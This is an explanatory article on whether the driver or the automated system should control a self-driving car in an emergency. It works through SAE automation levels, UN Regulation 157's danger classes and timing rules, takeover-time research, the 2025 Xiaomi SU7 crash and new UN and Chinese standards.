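# Who should control a self-driving car in an emergency: when the driver may take over, and when the driver's wish should give way to the safety of others

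## The question, and the kinds of car it concerns

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself for long stretches with little or no human help. Many such cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so either the person in the driver's seat or the automated driving system can control them. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that, while switched on, does the whole driving task under stated conditions. Whether the person or the system is driving hardly matters on an ordinary stretch of road, but in an emergency it can determine who gets hurt. The existing rules on which of them should have final control in an emergency are incomplete and conflict in places.

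Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the person at the wheel watches a film. A crate falls from a lorry and lands 60 metres ahead. The car brakes hard. The driver looks up, sees the crate and steers towards the hard shoulder, where a woman is standing beside her broken-down van. At 100 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in about two seconds and needs roughly 50 metres to stop under full braking on a dry road. If the car keeps braking in its lane, it will probably stop just short of the crate or hit it slowly, but if it follows the driver's steering, it will miss the crate and may hit the woman.

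The setting is a motorway because the main international rules for cars that let the driver look away, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allow the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. People on foot still turn up on such roads. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported in October that a Tesla had struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California, reportedly while in its "Full Self-Driving" mode. Despite its name, that mode is driver assistance. It steers and brakes, but the human must keep watching and remains the driver.

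The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is in which dangers the driver should have control. The answer depends largely on whether a person who was watching a film two seconds ago can see the danger, judge it and steer better than the car would. The second is when the interests of other people may override the driver's wish to have control, which can't be settled by measuring reaction times.

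Small changes to the case separate the two. Suppose the hard shoulder is empty and the driver is alone in the car. Nobody else has much at stake, so the argument is about whether the driver would do better than the system, and perhaps about whether people may take foolish risks with their own lives. Now suppose that the crate is a concrete block, that the car cannot stop in time, and that swerving would save the driver and kill the woman. The driver may be right that grabbing the wheel offers the best chance of survival. The objection to allowing it is that the woman would be killed, however skilled the driver is.

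### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. It sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the work between human and machine. That work consists of steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and the fallback. The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for, such as a type of road or a range of weather.

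| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | If the human asks for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | The human already has it |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | System lets go at once |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | System lets go at once |
| 3 | System | System | Human | System lets go at once |
| 4 | System | System | System, within stated conditions | System may delay |
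| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive | System may delay |

The level applies to the feature that is running, so one car can be at Level 0 in a side street, Level 2 on a main road and Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. The levels are not a ranking, so a Level 4 feature is not by definition better than a Level 3 one. The standard is also descriptive. Its last column records how engineers expect each kind of system to behave when a person wants to take back control, but does not specify how it should behave.

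A *transition demand* is the car's request that the human take back control (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"). A *takeover* is when the human resumes driving, whether or not the car asked for it. If nobody responds to a transition demand, the car makes a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, an automatic stop. Under the United Nations regulation, the car slows fairly gently with its hazard lights on, and it may begin this manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the demand unless the system or the vehicle has a serious fault.

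*Driver override* occurs when the driver's steering, braking or accelerating replaces what the system is doing. It is not always a takeover. A driver who brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel overrides its control of speed and triggers a transition demand, but the system keeps steering. *System override* occurs when the car replaces, weakens or ignores the driver's input. In the United Nations text, however, "system override" refers to the driver's act.

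In the motorway case, the car may well issue a transition demand as it brakes, since the regulation lists a load falling from a truck as an example of an event that calls for one. With the crate two seconds away, the demand is of little use. The driver's pull on the wheel is a driver override. If the car weakens or ignores that pull, that is a system override, and the takeover does not happen.

### How the question changes from car to car

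In a car with driver assistance, at Levels 1 and 2, the human is always driving. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE levels, gives the rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. Regulation No. 171, the United Nations rules for "driver control assistance systems", places these systems at Level 2 and forbids them to impair the driver's control of the vehicle. The driver should therefore always have control, and the remaining question is whether some other device may briefly act against the driver, as automatic emergency braking can. SAE International leaves such devices out of its levels, reasoning that a brief intervention does not change who is driving.

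Level 3 is the hard case because the driver may look away, and so may know less about the road than anyone else involved, yet SAE International expects the system to give up control as soon as the driver asks. It expects this because the human is the fallback at Level 3 and has to be able to step in even when the system has detected no problem. The standard gives the example of a broken suspension component, which the system may not be monitoring but a person can feel through the seat. Access to the wheel is therefore a safety feature, and a car that refuses it loses some protection, but in the motorway case the same access puts the woman in danger.

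A person who switches on a Level 4 feature becomes a passenger, with no duty to respond. If the car has a steering wheel, the passenger may ask to drive, but the system may delay handing over control to smooth the change or prevent a hazard. SAE International gives two examples. In a tight bend, the system may hand over control gradually, as the passenger's steering shows that they are fully engaged. In a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles, the system may leave the convoy first, because a human may not be able to drive safely that close to the vehicle in front.

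In a driverless taxi, nobody on board is driving or standing by to take over. If the vehicle was built only for driverless use, passengers may have no more than an emergency stop, which makes the car pull over if there is room or stop where it is. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that the head of the US road-safety regulator has questioned whether such cars need manual controls at all. The question then narrows to when a passenger may make the car stop, which still matters because a sudden stop in a lane of moving traffic can endanger the people behind.

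In late 2026, the visible growth is at the two ends of this range. The December edition of Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip and growing robotaxi fleets on three continents. Driver assistance is also becoming more capable. Mercedes-Benz is bringing a system that assists from starting point to destination to the United States, with early access in some Californian cities from December, as Walford (2026) reported in the November edition. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, praised the way drivers can nudge the car through awkward spots, a form of shared control. The review calls it a "Level 2++" system, a label that is not in the SAE scheme; the person at the wheel is still the driver. Level 3 has moved more slowly. Mercedes-Benz withdrew its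 Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams in January 2026. General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Volkswagen is testing Level 3 on public roads in Hefei, China, but its permit does not allow it to sell such cars to customers, and it is aiming for 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

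### Three forms of altruistic waiver

In an altruistic waiver, the driver gives up control, by choice or by rule, to protect other people. "Altruistic" refers to whom the waiver protects, not to the driver's motives, and in two of its three forms the driver may not have agreed to it.

The form closest to the everyday sense of the word is a choice the owner makes in advance, such as a setting that stops the wheel from responding if turning it would steer the car at a pedestrian. Switching on a Level 4 feature is similar, because it turns the driver into a passenger whose later requests the car may delay, though most people who do it presumably want to read or rest and are not thinking of pedestrians. The owner consents to an advance choice, but without knowing what the emergency will be, and the choice may also bind someone who borrows or hires the car and has not agreed to it.

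The law or the maker can also impose a waiver, whether or not the driver likes it. SAE International notes that, to reduce the risk of a crash, a maker may design a Level 4 or 5 system so that the user cannot take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Lawmakers are still working out the rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Governments have six months to object to the draft regulation (United Nations, 2026), and that period is still running. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, lists an October proposal for changes from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. For one class of system, they want the car to begin handing over only if it can assess the user as available to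 drive. They worry that readers could think the present wording requires the car to start a handover whenever the user asks.

The remaining form is a waiver that the car applies at the moment of danger. The driver can use the wheel throughout the trip, except for a second or two when using it would cause harm. The introduction to the United Nations regulation for Level 3 cars states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but two later paragraphs add exceptions. If the system detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent collision risk, a defined class of danger, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input. While the car is carrying out an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching the system off until the risk has passed. Both provisions are optional, so a maker can build a car that uses them or one that always yields to the driver. In practice, the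 car's refusal therefore depends on a decision the maker took earlier, within legal limits.

On the motorway, these provisions would allow the car to resist the pull towards the hard shoulder, provided that its sensors had detected the woman and the system had worked out where the swerve would lead. Deciding at the moment of danger is attractive because the refusal is based on the actual scene, and the driver loses no more control than the scene requires. But a system that misses the woman will allow the swerve, and one that wrongly detects a person may block a swerve that the driver needed.

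The same provisions also apply when nobody else is at risk. Their definition of an imminent collision risk includes obstacles as well as road users, so the car may also resist a driver who is steering into a bridge pillar. In that case, the refusal protects the driver from their own mistake. The regulation treats the two cases alike, but the justification for refusing differs, and a driver who would accept being overruled for the woman's sake might still object to being overruled for their own.

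## How dangers are sorted into classes

The United Nations regulation for Level 3 motorway systems sorts dangers into five classes: planned events, unplanned events, imminent collision risks, failures and severe failures. The class determines what the car has to do and how much time the driver gets. The provisions that would let the car resist the driver's pull towards the hard shoulder apply only to imminent collision risks. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

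| Class | What triggers it | Who should act | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Something known in advance, such as the motorway exit | The human, after a transition demand | The demand comes early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event | Something unknown in advance but very likely to happen, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck | The human, after a transition demand | The demand comes on detection |
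| Failure | A single fault in the automated system, such as a dead sensor | The human, after a transition demand | The demand comes immediately on detection |
| Severe failure | A rare fault that makes the system unsafe, or a fault in the vehicle itself, such as failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure | The car, while it tries to make a safe handover possible | The car may start its automatic stop at once |
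| Imminent collision risk | A collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid | The car | At once, with full braking if necessary |

Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must demand that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres during the ten seconds it must wait for a response, and another 96 metres while stopping at 4 m/s², the normal limit for a minimum risk manoeuvre. The demand must therefore come at least about 375 metres before the exit. For an unplanned event, the driver gets whatever time is left after the car detects it. The regulation also requires every demand to leave enough time for a safe handover, but no car can ensure this when a load has just fallen off a truck.

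The car must respond to an imminent collision risk with an emergency manoeuvre, which means braking as hard as necessary, swerving where appropriate, or both. Any braking demand by the system above 5.0 m/s² also counts as an emergency manoeuvre, whatever prompted it.

Where that line falls on the road depends on speed. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in *v*²/2*a*, which is 77 metres at 100 km/h and 5 m/s². The crate in the motorway case landed 60 metres ahead. Stopping short of it requires braking at about 6.4 m/s², so it is an imminent collision risk. If it had landed 100 metres ahead, 3.9 m/s² would have been enough, and it would have been only an unplanned event. The classes overlap, and a danger can move from one to another as the car gets closer.

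For a top speed of 100 km/h, the regulation requires sensors that reach at least 90 metres ahead, 13 metres more than the car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s². A stationary object in plain view should therefore seldom become an imminent collision risk. Most dangers in that class appear late, such as a falling load, a car that cuts in, or a stopped vehicle revealed when the car in front changes lanes.

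### Time to collision and the cut-in rule

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until impact if both objects keep their speed and course. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed. The car is 60 metres from the crate and closing at 27.8 metres per second, so the TTC is 2.2 seconds. Because TTC ignores braking, it shows how urgent a situation is but doesn't predict a crash.

The regulation uses it for cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane just ahead. The car must avoid the collision if

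TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term comes from the stopping distance. To lose a closing speed of v_rel by braking at 6 m/s², the car needs a gap of v_rel²/(2 × 6), and without braking it would cross that gap in v_rel/(2 × 6) seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the first term is 0.69 seconds and the threshold is 1.04 seconds.

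| Closing speed | Threshold TTC | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m |
| 90 km/h | 2.43 s | 61 m |

The measurement applies when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. For the rule to apply, that vehicle must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If it swerves in with less room than the formula requires, this rule no longer obliges the car to avoid the collision. The car must still try to reduce the risk, and the regulation forbids the system to switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. A maker therefore can't design a car that hands control to the driver at the last moment because it can't avoid a collision.

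These boundaries depend on negotiation as well as physics. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020) records that in September 2020, three months after the regulation was adopted, the carmakers' international association proposed clarifying both the definition of an imminent collision and the time to collision in the cut-in rule.

### The careful driver as a yardstick

When no specific rule covers a danger, the system has to keep the risk at least as low as a "competent and careful human driver" could. A maker therefore cannot excuse a crash by pointing out that no formula covered it. The regulation also forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and an annex offers simulations of such a driver as guidance on which ones are preventable.

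One simulated driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach a braking deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². If a car cuts in at the formula's limit, at a closing speed of 30 km/h, and its movement has already been noticeable for 0.72 seconds, this driver starts braking 0.43 seconds after the tyre reaches the measuring point and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 19 km/h. The automated system has to avoid that collision, so for this kind of cut-in the regulation requires more than a careful human could do. Its annex acknowledges that a system may prevent some collisions that a human could not.

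A collision that counts as unavoidable under one driver model can count as a failure under another. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared the regulation's two models at the time with two others. In three of the four, the driver either does nothing or brakes fully. Careful drivers often ease off early to avoid danger, and the authors built the fourth model to do the same. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of danger between "safe" and "unsafe". They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios, and their model was the most suitable of the four when they checked it against real traffic data. It then became part of a proposal to amend the regulation.

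The wider rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 set a similar standard, requiring an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reported. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### What controllability assumes

Carmakers also sort hazards at the design stage, using ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the possible malfunctions, combine each one with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the situation arises. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for someone to avert the harm, from "controllable in general" to "difficult or impossible to control". *On the Application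 of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that this person is an average driver in suitable condition with standard training.

The sum of the three numbers determines the safety requirement, called the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The highest possible total, 10, gives ASIL D, the strictest level. Each point below 10 lowers the level by one letter, down to ASIL A at 7.

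A fault that makes the steering pull gently to one side at motorway speed might be rated S3 and E4. If the driver is holding the wheel and can easily correct the pull, controllability is C1, the total is 8 and the requirement is ASIL B. If the person in the seat is watching a film and nobody corrects the pull, controllability is C3, the total is 10 and the requirement is ASIL D. The fault, the road and the possible injuries are the same in both cases, so the requirement differs only because of the assumption about the driver.

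Controllability is a poor basis for deciding who should have control, because the rating already depends on an assumption about whether the driver will intervene. Engineers who assume that a capable driver will intervene can build to a lower standard than those who assume nobody will, and the finished car then relies more on the driver. A C3 rating, for example, may only reflect a decision to let the driver look away from the road.

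It is also unclear what to assume about automated cars. The 2018 paper expects controllability ratings to rise to C3 in general from Level 3 upwards, since the driver may be unable to control the car at all. Its examples, which include blindness and a lack of driver training, fit driverless cars better than Level 3, where the human has to be able to take over. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, write that without human intervention, analysts must either treat the event as uncontrollable or depart from the standard. The first choice raises costs, because older parts of the car that the automated system relies on must then meet stricter requirements, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out. That paper also notes that controllability covers other people at risk as well as the driver, so a pedestrian's chance of jumping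 clear can count.

In the motorway case, the driver and the system act within the same two seconds. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, identified a need to re-examine controllability for this kind of shared control. The controllability scale runs from drivers who can easily avert the harm to drivers who cannot, but it has no rating for a driver whose steering would cause the harm.

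### Does urgency decide who acts?

Under the United Nations classes, the car seems to handle the most urgent dangers and the human the slower, foreseeable ones. This split makes sense because a car can start braking in a fraction of a second, while a person who has looked away must first find out what is happening. Planned events and imminent collision risks fit this pattern well.

A severe failure, such as a burst tyre or a dead control unit, can be as urgent as a crate in the road, but the automated system itself may be what has failed. The regulation allows for the possibility that a system in this state may be unable to meet the other requirements. It permits the car to begin an automatic stop at once and requires it to aim for a safe handover to the driver. Makers may choose different strategies for different faults, subject to assessment by the testing body.

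The pattern also overstates how many dangers are left to the human. The system handles many slow and foreseeable problems itself, such as keeping its distance from the car in front, adapting its speed to the weather and, if suitably equipped, steering around an obstacle that blocks part of the lane. The human gets only the dangers that the system cannot handle and that leave time for a handover. If the human does not respond, the system stops the car. What the system and the human can each handle explains this division better than urgency does, though urgency matters because it limits what a human can do.

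The classes also define the car's duties, but they do not forbid the driver to act. In the motorway case, the class requires the car to brake for the crate but does not determine whether the driver's pull on the wheel should take effect.

### What the classes leave out

An imminent collision risk can involve an obstacle or a road user, so an empty box and a person at the same distance and closing speed fall into the same class. Other parts of the regulation do have specific rules for pedestrians. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at walking pace, close to the middle of its path. At higher speeds, it only has to use strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

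The rules on swerving come closest to addressing who would be hurt. The system may cross a lane marking in an emergency only if this is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking would be, and it must not hit anyone in its predicted path. Under these rules, the system could not swerve into the woman on the hard shoulder. But they give no method for weighing a large benefit to the occupants against a small risk to a bystander, and they apply only to swerves made by the system. ISO 26262 grades the severity of injuries, but its grades do not distinguish the person who chose to use the automated system from the person standing beside a broken-down van.

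The classes also depend on what the car has detected. A dead sensor is a failure, but a software misreading of data from a working sensor is not. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) states that ISO 26262 excludes the second problem because the standard does not address how well a system performs when nothing is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. The United Nations regulation provides that a single perception error should not lead to a hazardous event, and leaves the manufacturer to show how the design achieves this.

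None of the danger classes includes a measure of the software's confidence in what it has detected. If the software misidentifies a plastic bag as a concrete block and brakes at 7 m/s², the braking officially counts as an emergency manoeuvre, although the only danger is to the people behind.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading driverless vehicles on their ability to reach a safe stop, from T0 (best) to T3 (worst). The scheme compares the grade the maker claims for the design with the grade that tests support in a particular scene, such as one with sun glare or a blocked hard shoulder. If the tested grade is worse by two or more, the maker's claim is invalid for those conditions until the design or the permitted conditions change. The thresholds still need to be calibrated for each type of vehicle and setting.

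A similar comparison would be useful for the danger classes. A car whose sensors reach 90 metres on a test track may detect much less when driving into low sun, and a crate it could have braked for gently then becomes an emergency. The United Nations regulation requires the car to compensate when conditions shorten its detection range, for example by slowing down, but this works only if the system detects the loss of range.

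## Whether a driver can take over in time

Under the danger classes, the driver takes over only when the system cannot handle a problem and there seems to be time for a handover. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the car can keep driving safely after it signals the driver to take over, and on how long a person who was watching a film needs before they can drive. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, sets limits on the first period, while the second has to be measured in experiments.

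### From the request to the standstill

Under Regulation 157, a transition demand starts with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. A film playing on the car's own screen stops at once, but the rule does not cover a phone in the driver's hand. The system keeps driving and may slow down, but it may normally stop only if something such as a blocked lane requires it.

Within four seconds of the demand, the car must strengthen the warning, add a vibration, and keep the warning at that level until the demand ends. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins its minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. A driver can end the demand before then by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road ahead or the mirrors.

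At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 36.1 metres per second. The table assumes the car holds this speed for ten seconds and then brakes at a constant 4 m/s², the hardest it should normally brake.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car signals the demand and its screens stop showing entertainment | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning grows stronger and includes a vibration | 144 m |
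| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 361 m |
| About 19 s | The car stands still | 524 m |

The last 163 metres are the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*. Gentler braking would lengthen it. The car may brake harder for very short periods, for instance to jolt the driver into paying attention.

A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder if that is the safest place to stop. It normally waits three seconds before starting to move across. If no better place is within reach, it stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on. The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. The car then stays there until someone drives it away, and the system will not switch on again until the driver has restarted the engine.

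After a severe failure, the ten-second wait no longer applies. If the car immediately starts braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, it stops after nine seconds and 163 metres. It may also brake harder, which leaves the driver even less time to take over.

The ten seconds determine when the car may begin to stop, but a danger can arrive before they have passed. Sensors that reach 90 metres, the minimum for a top speed of 100 km/h, detect a stationary object 3.2 seconds ahead at that speed. Ten seconds' notice would require a range of 278 metres. Unless its sensors far exceed the minimum, a car can therefore give the full ten seconds' notice only of problems that it learns about from a map or traffic data, or that develop slowly, such as worsening weather. If a collision becomes imminent before the driver has taken over, the system is still driving and has to make the emergency manoeuvre itself.

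### What the car checks about the driver

A transition demand only works if someone can answer it, so the car must monitor the person in the driver's seat. If that person leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a demand. It must also judge whether the driver is available to take over. The regulation treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Its examples include blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the driving controls.

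As soon as the driver fails this test, the car must give a distinctive warning. If the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after passing the test. In the worst case, the system relies on the old signs of availability for 30 seconds, warns the driver for 15, and waits another ten after demanding that the driver take over. At 130 km/h the car travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds, and it needs another 163 metres to stop. But a system that detects closed eyes may treat the driver as unavailable straight away, and a careful maker would presumably build it to do so.

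The larger weakness is that the test can detect an empty seat or a sleeping driver but not an inattentive one. Someone absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, so they count as available under the regulation while knowing nothing about the lorry in front or the woman on the hard shoulder. The system does not check where the driver is looking until the handover, and even then a glance at the road does not prove that the driver has understood what is there.

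### How long people take

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 people in a driving simulator and gave them a distracting visual task while the car drove itself. The car signalled them to take over five or seven seconds before it would reach an accident blocking the lane. On average, drivers first steered or braked after about two seconds when they had five seconds' notice, and after about three when they had seven.

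Those drivers had an obstacle in front of them. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control when asked, with no hazard ahead. Its 26 participants sat in a simulated car travelling at 113 km/h. Their median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, by which time the car could already have stopped if Regulation 157 had applied.

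*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, the broadest collection of results, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they held a device or were doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, and faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. These findings support the regulation's requirements for a sound or vibration and for blanking the car's screens. They also suggest that a phone, which the blanking rule does not cover, is one of the worst things for a driver to be using.

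If a car gives only the average takeover time as notice, many drivers will respond too late. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in the conditions where the average was longer, so a distracting activity slows some drivers more than others. It produces more very slow drivers, whom a safety margin has to cover.

Urgency makes the averages even harder to interpret. Drivers in the 2013 experiment responded faster when they had less time, but the faster responses were generally worse, with fewer checks of the mirrors and blind spot.

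### From touching the wheel to driving well

Most of these times end when the driver touches a control, or when steering or braking passes a small threshold. Driving well takes longer, because a driver who has left all the steering to the system has to see what is ahead, find out what is beside and behind, choose a response and carry it out with the right amount of force.

*Transition to manual* (2014), by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, measured how long drivers took to regain steady control after the automation switched off. In their simulator, this happened either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. In both conditions, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before their position in the lane became stable. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

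How long a driver needs to take over depends on what they have to do next, so not every handover needs 40 seconds. Holding a straight course takes little preparation, and a driver who wanders slightly within an empty lane isn't in much danger. Most drivers would cope with a gentle bend well before their steering had fully settled. Swerving between a crate and a parked van is harder because the driver must steer precisely and know what is on both sides in the first seconds, when their steering is least steady.

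In the motorway case, the car would reach the crate in 2.2 seconds at an unchanged speed. In the more urgent of the two conditions in the 2013 study, drivers took about two seconds on average to begin steering or braking. An average driver would therefore begin to act at about the moment the car would have reached the crate. The car's own braking gives the driver a little more time, but hardly enough to check the hard shoulder.

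There are limits to how far simulator results apply to real driving. Participants know that a simulated crash hurts nobody and that they will probably have to take over during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. An owner whose car has driven itself without incident for six months has had no such practice, and may be drowsy or have a laptop on their knees.

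*Transition to manual: Comparing simulator with on-road control transitions* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers generally took over faster on the road than in a simulator, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. It compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people in a Tesla on a public motorway. The times in the two settings were strongly correlated, so a simulator is probably better at showing which conditions slow people down than at measuring exactly how long they take. The comparison covered only calm handovers, and a Tesla driver has to keep watching the road. It would be too dangerous to test on a real motorway how drivers watching a film respond to a sudden obstacle.

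### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

Even a fast response may achieve little, as a fatal crash in China shows. On the evening of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance system. Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline based on the car's data.

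| Clock time | Event, by Xiaomi's account |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system is on and the car is travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The system warns the driver about mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The system warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The system warns of an obstacle and starts to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal about a third of the way |
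| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last recorded speed before impact is 97 km/h |

According to these times, the driver had control about one second after the warning, and the crash followed one to three seconds later. By the usual measure of takeover time, this was an excellent response, much quicker than the average in the 129 studies. But the car had slowed by less than 20 km/h by the last recorded reading.

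The timeline doesn't show whether anyone could have avoided the crash, because it gives the time of impact only to within a two-second window. At 116 km/h, a car needs about 65 metres to stop under hard braking of 8 m/s². If the barrier was two seconds away when the warning came, it was at most 64 metres ahead, and even braking fully at once would barely have been enough. If it was four seconds away, it could have been up to 129 metres ahead, and a driver who braked fully after one second could have stopped in time. The clock times are also given in whole seconds, which adds to the uncertainty.

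Because the system was driver assistance, the driver was supposed to be watching the road all along and was already responsible for driving without a transition demand. In principle, they could have seen the roadworks before the system did. This makes the case weaker evidence about Level 3. With either kind of system, though, a driver who relies on the car to notice a danger may get the warning when little time remains, and with driver assistance no rule guarantees them ten seconds.

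Many people are in this position. In the first half of 2026, 70.5 per cent of new passenger vehicles sold in China had Level 2 driver assistance, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). In Europe, a United Nations working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that let driver assistance do more. The European Transport Safety Council criticised the change, calling the newly allowed technology "risky" in the headline of its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

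### China's standard and the new United Nations rules

China published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A Level 3 car will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over and show clearly whether automated driving is ready, on or off. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must make a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself. China Daily reported that the system must also be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver.

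The standard applies to cars and goods vehicles but not to automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It would not have covered the system in the Xiaomi SU7, which was Level 2. Chinese regulators have introduced separate standards for Level 2 systems this year.

The wider United Nations rules approved in June 2026, Regulation 185, are not yet in force. Under the United Nations notification of 30 July, they will fail only if more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries outside that agreement, including the United States, China and Canada. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the parallel text does not bind a country until that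 country writes it into its own law. They expect the European Union to make Regulation 185 a condition for selling cars at Level 3 and above.

Both texts separate features that need a "fallback user", someone who must take over when asked, from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, explains that a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is ready, or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Regulation 157 already requires much the same. The driver must be ready before the system can be switched on, and the system must keep checking readiness during the trip. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a demand to take over, the system must also confirm that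 the driver is attentive.

The new draft rules assess safety differently from Regulation 157. They depend more on the maker's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A maker can then set the warning time to suit its car and likely users, which is sensible because takeover times vary widely. But an assessor has to judge whether the maker's evidence includes enough drivers who are slow to take over.

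Two European Commission proposals from April 2026 show that this is unsettled. One, for the guidance that accompanies the regulation, would have makers test with a range of people who resemble the expected users, not only engineers, and encourages them to explain how they chose the number of participants. The other, on how much testing of the fallback response is sufficient, removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

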